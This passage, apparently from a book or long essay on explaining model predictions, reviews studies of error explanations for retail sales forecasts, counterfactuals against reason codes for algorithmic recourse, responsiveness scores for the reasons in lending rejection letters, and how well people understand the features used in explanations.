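Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, tested a closely related method on 75 people. They worked with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer whose analysts hesitated to adopt complex models that sometimes made large errors. Their model forecast a store's sales over four weeks from 45 features, such as floor area and number of staff. They trained it on records from 2010 to 2013 and tested it on the next two years, and it made large errors in 4% of those test cases. An error counted as large if it exceeded the upper quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles.

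For each large error, the method works as follows:

1. Use LIME to pick the five features that matter most to the forecast.
2. Find the ordinary range of each feature among cases with reasonable forecasts.
3. Draw 10,000 random values from that range, put each in place of the store's actual value, and query the model again.
4. Keep the values that bring the forecast close enough to the actual sales for the error no longer to count as large.
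5. Report the average of these values, plus or minus one standard deviation, as the feature's "reasonable range". Also report whether predicted sales rise or fall with the feature.

Like a correcting shift, this explanation holds the outcome fixed and changes the features, but it gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. For example, one store in the paper had a floor area of 2,014, above the reasonable range of 972 to 1,725. Its other four features were also above their ranges.

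The house that sold for 21 shows how to read such a range. Suppose that an error of 5 or more counts as large and that ordinary values run from −4 to 4. If only the rooms feature changes, every r between −1.75 and 0.75 gives a reasonable prediction. The average of these values is −0.5, the same value that the rooms-only shift of −2 reaches. The reported range is −1.22 to 0.22, which leaves out about two-fifths of the values that work.

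A reader can also go wrong by combining the changes. The method changes one feature at a time, so each range assumes that the other features stay as they are. The range for poor households would be centred on 1.67. A reader who moved both features to the middle of their ranges would get a prediction of 13, as far below the sale price as the original prediction was above it. A reader could easily make this mistake with a table that shows five features outside their ranges.

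The method also assumes that large errors come from unusual feature values. When Lucic and colleagues checked this on their test data, all five features were outside their ranges in 48% of the cases with large errors, but also in 24% of the cases with reasonable forecasts. Because large errors are rare, these figures imply that only about 8% of the cases with all five features outside their ranges had a large error, so an analyst who distrusted every such forecast would usually be wrong.

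#### The user study

The 75 participants were staff of the retailer, including data scientists and senior managers, and people from the University of Amsterdam. Forty-four saw explanations and 31 did not. Everyone first saw a plot of predicted against actual sales and a chart of how often large errors occurred.

The people with explanations then answered three questions. For two of them, they saw a store's features and the explanation and judged whether the forecast would have a large error; 84.1% answered each correctly. For the third, they were told the result and asked how the features would have to change for the forecast to be reasonable, and 75.0% answered correctly. These results show that most people could read the table, but they are weaker evidence that people understood the model, because a participant could answer by checking whether each value was inside its range.

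Both groups also rated four statements before and after. Those who had seen explanations agreed significantly more that they understood why the model makes large errors. There was no significant difference in whether they trusted the model, would support using it, or thought its outputs mostly reasonable. This may not be a flaw in the explanations, since learning why a model fails is not always a reason to trust it. But the control group saw no explanation, so the study can't show that this kind works better than another. The researchers also recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, though the groups' initial attitudes did not differ significantly.

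Lucic and colleagues had planned to give the control group LIME explanations. In a trial run, employees shown LIME's output could not make sense of questions about errors. LIME's top features were also nearly the same whether the error was large or not. Advertising costs, for example, took up 18.8% of the top-five places for large errors and 18.7% for reasonable forecasts. These results independently support the argument that LIME does not explain deviations, and they predate the theorem by Idé's group. But the trial run was not a measured comparison, and nobody seems to have tested LIME's slopes together with the size and sign of the error.

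### Counterfactuals against lists of reasons

Direct comparisons exist for a different task, which is helping people reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would reverse the decision, but the algorithm that chooses the change lacks some information about the person. It might recommend earning $10,000 more to someone who can't work extra shifts because of childcare, when using less credit by paying with a debit card might have been enough.

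*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested this concern in three experiments. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. They read the rejection letter, which included an explanation, and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm had no data on the course timetable. In one version, the recommended courses fit the timetable, and in the other, following the recommendation caused delays.

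The simplest explanation was a list of reason codes, meaning the features that had affected the decision most. The experiments compared other formats with it:

| Format | Success on reapplying, compared with reason codes | Timing when the timetable clashed |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | about the same | later acceptance |
| Feature attributions, which add the size of each feature's importance | no significant improvement | no significant improvement |
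| Two counterfactuals | higher | later acceptance |

Counterfactuals did not bring more acceptances than reason codes, although the researchers had predicted they would. They did cause delays when the timetable clashed, as predicted. Most people given counterfactuals wrote that they had focused on getting the student accepted, while people given lists of features more often considered both acceptance and speed. Having a ready-made answer seems to have discouraged the counterfactual group from looking for a better one.

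Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even though they often did as well or better with them. This supports Ide's distrust of satisfaction as a measure, but not his kind of explanation. A correcting shift is also a single ready-made answer. Listing the single-feature shifts next to it would give the reader more choice, much like showing several counterfactuals, which led to more acceptances in the experiment but did not prevent the delays.

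The results may not carry over to a building operator looking for a fault, because the participants wanted a different decision in future and had no deviation from a prediction to explain. They were also advising fictional students, whereas real applicants know their own circumstances and have more reason to think about them.

### The reasons a rejected borrower receives

In lending, many people already receive lists of reasons. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" to people they refuse credit. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), companies typically comply by sending a letter that lists the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, recommends listing up to four. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation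 in high-risk areas. Cheon and colleagues note that many such rules give no clear directions for constructing an explanation.

A letter of this kind has several purposes. It can reveal that a protected characteristic such as age influenced the decision, or that the lender had wrong information. It can also help the applicant get approval next time, and this is the purpose that the researchers tested. They define a feature's responsiveness score as

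μⱼ(x) = the share of allowed changes to feature j after which the model approves the applicant

where x is the applicant's current data. Suppose a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for the number of loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so its score is 1. She can't change her age, which therefore scores 0. The allowed changes follow rules that a person has to write down, such as that late payments come in whole numbers and that a longer account history also means a higher age.

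Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending tables and wrote a four-feature explanation for every rejected applicant. For logistic regression, a simple linear type of classifier, they found the following:

| Share of rejected applicants | HELOC (5,842 people) | German credit (1,000) | Give Me Some Credit (120,268) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could get approval by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
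| SHAP list includes such a feature | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| LIME list includes such a feature | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
| SHAP list includes one after removing features nobody can change | 29.7% | 34.9% | 66.9% |

On the HELOC table, which covers home-equity credit, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations listed no feature that could get the applicant approved if changed alone. Some of these failures were unavoidable because no single change could have helped 59% of the applicants: 36.8% needed to change several features together, and 22.2% could not get approval by any allowed change. Among the 41% whom one change could help, SHAP listed a suitable feature for slightly more than half. SHAP did much worse on the German table, where almost three-quarters of the rejected applicants could have been approved by changing one feature, but SHAP listed no such feature for any of them.

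Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, helps, but many lists still contain nothing useful because changing the remaining features may not be enough to alter the person's result. The choice of model also matters, since replacing logistic regression with boosted trees raised the share of rejected HELOC applicants with no route to approval from 22.2% to 53.1%. A regulator would not notice this increase by reading individual letters.

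#### Direction and distance

Naming a feature that could help may not be enough to guide the applicant if the letter omits which way to change it and how far. To study this, the researchers trained boosted trees on a version of Give Me Some Credit that kept the original numbers instead of converting them to categories. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they reduced this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. Reducing it to 66% would therefore work, but reducing it further to 55% would not.

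For another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. But anyone who saw "monthly income" in a rejection letter would naturally try to earn more. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations contained even one feature that worked on its own, kept working beyond some threshold, and needed to move in the direction people would expect. No explanation contained only features that met all three conditions.

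A counterfactual explanation would supply the missing direction and distance. But "earn 581 less" is absurd advice, even if it describes the model accurately. It is much more useful to a modeller or an auditor, as evidence that the model has learned something it shouldn't have.

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing the features for the letter by their responsiveness scores. Building the list this way guarantees that every feature on it would work on its own, so their perfect results on this measure are no surprise. On HELOC, only 41% of rejected applicants would get such a list, with 2.3 reasons on average. For people who cannot get approval at all, the researchers suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators. Withholding it would avoid false hope, but it could also hide evidence of an error or discrimination. It would be better to send two lists, one of what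 drove the decision and one of what could change it, and to say plainly when the second is empty.

These experiments are calculations on data, and no applicant read any of the letters. Their results also seem to conflict with those of the internship task, where reason codes performed well. Reason codes probably worked there because the counsellors could choose courses to address the reasons they saw, whereas the lending lists often consist of features that the applicant can't change or can't change enough.

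### Whether people understand the features

All these formats rely on the reader knowing what the features mean. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two tables. One was about telephone customers who might switch company, and the other contained medical measurements for predicting whether someone smokes. Each feature received about 30 ratings.

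The researchers then trained two models per table, one on the five most informative features and the other on the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the medical table, the second model used age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. All the models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the two classes) of about 75%. The researchers turned the SHAP scores into short sentences, for example that a customer will probably leave because of a month-to-month contract and above-average monthly charges.

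The analysis covered 119 of the 126 people recruited to judge these explanations. Of these, 59 rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with familiar features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone table and 0.08 points higher for the medical table, but neither difference was statistically significant. The other 60 saw pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with familiar features in 185 of 300 choices for the telephone table and 200 of 300 for the medical table, significantly more often than chance.

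The preference is clear, but it concerns which explanation people felt they understood. Upadhyay's participants liked reason codes least and still did well with them, so asking people whether they understand can't safely replace testing them. Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring objective comprehension next. For example, a researcher could ask readers what the model would predict for a slightly different customer.

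Using familiar features may matter even more for correcting shifts than for contribution scores. People gave surprisingly low ratings to hearing in the right ear, a simple feature, and the researchers suspect the units of measurement were the reason. Readers can ignore units in contribution scores but not in shifts, as the diabetes patient's s5 showed.
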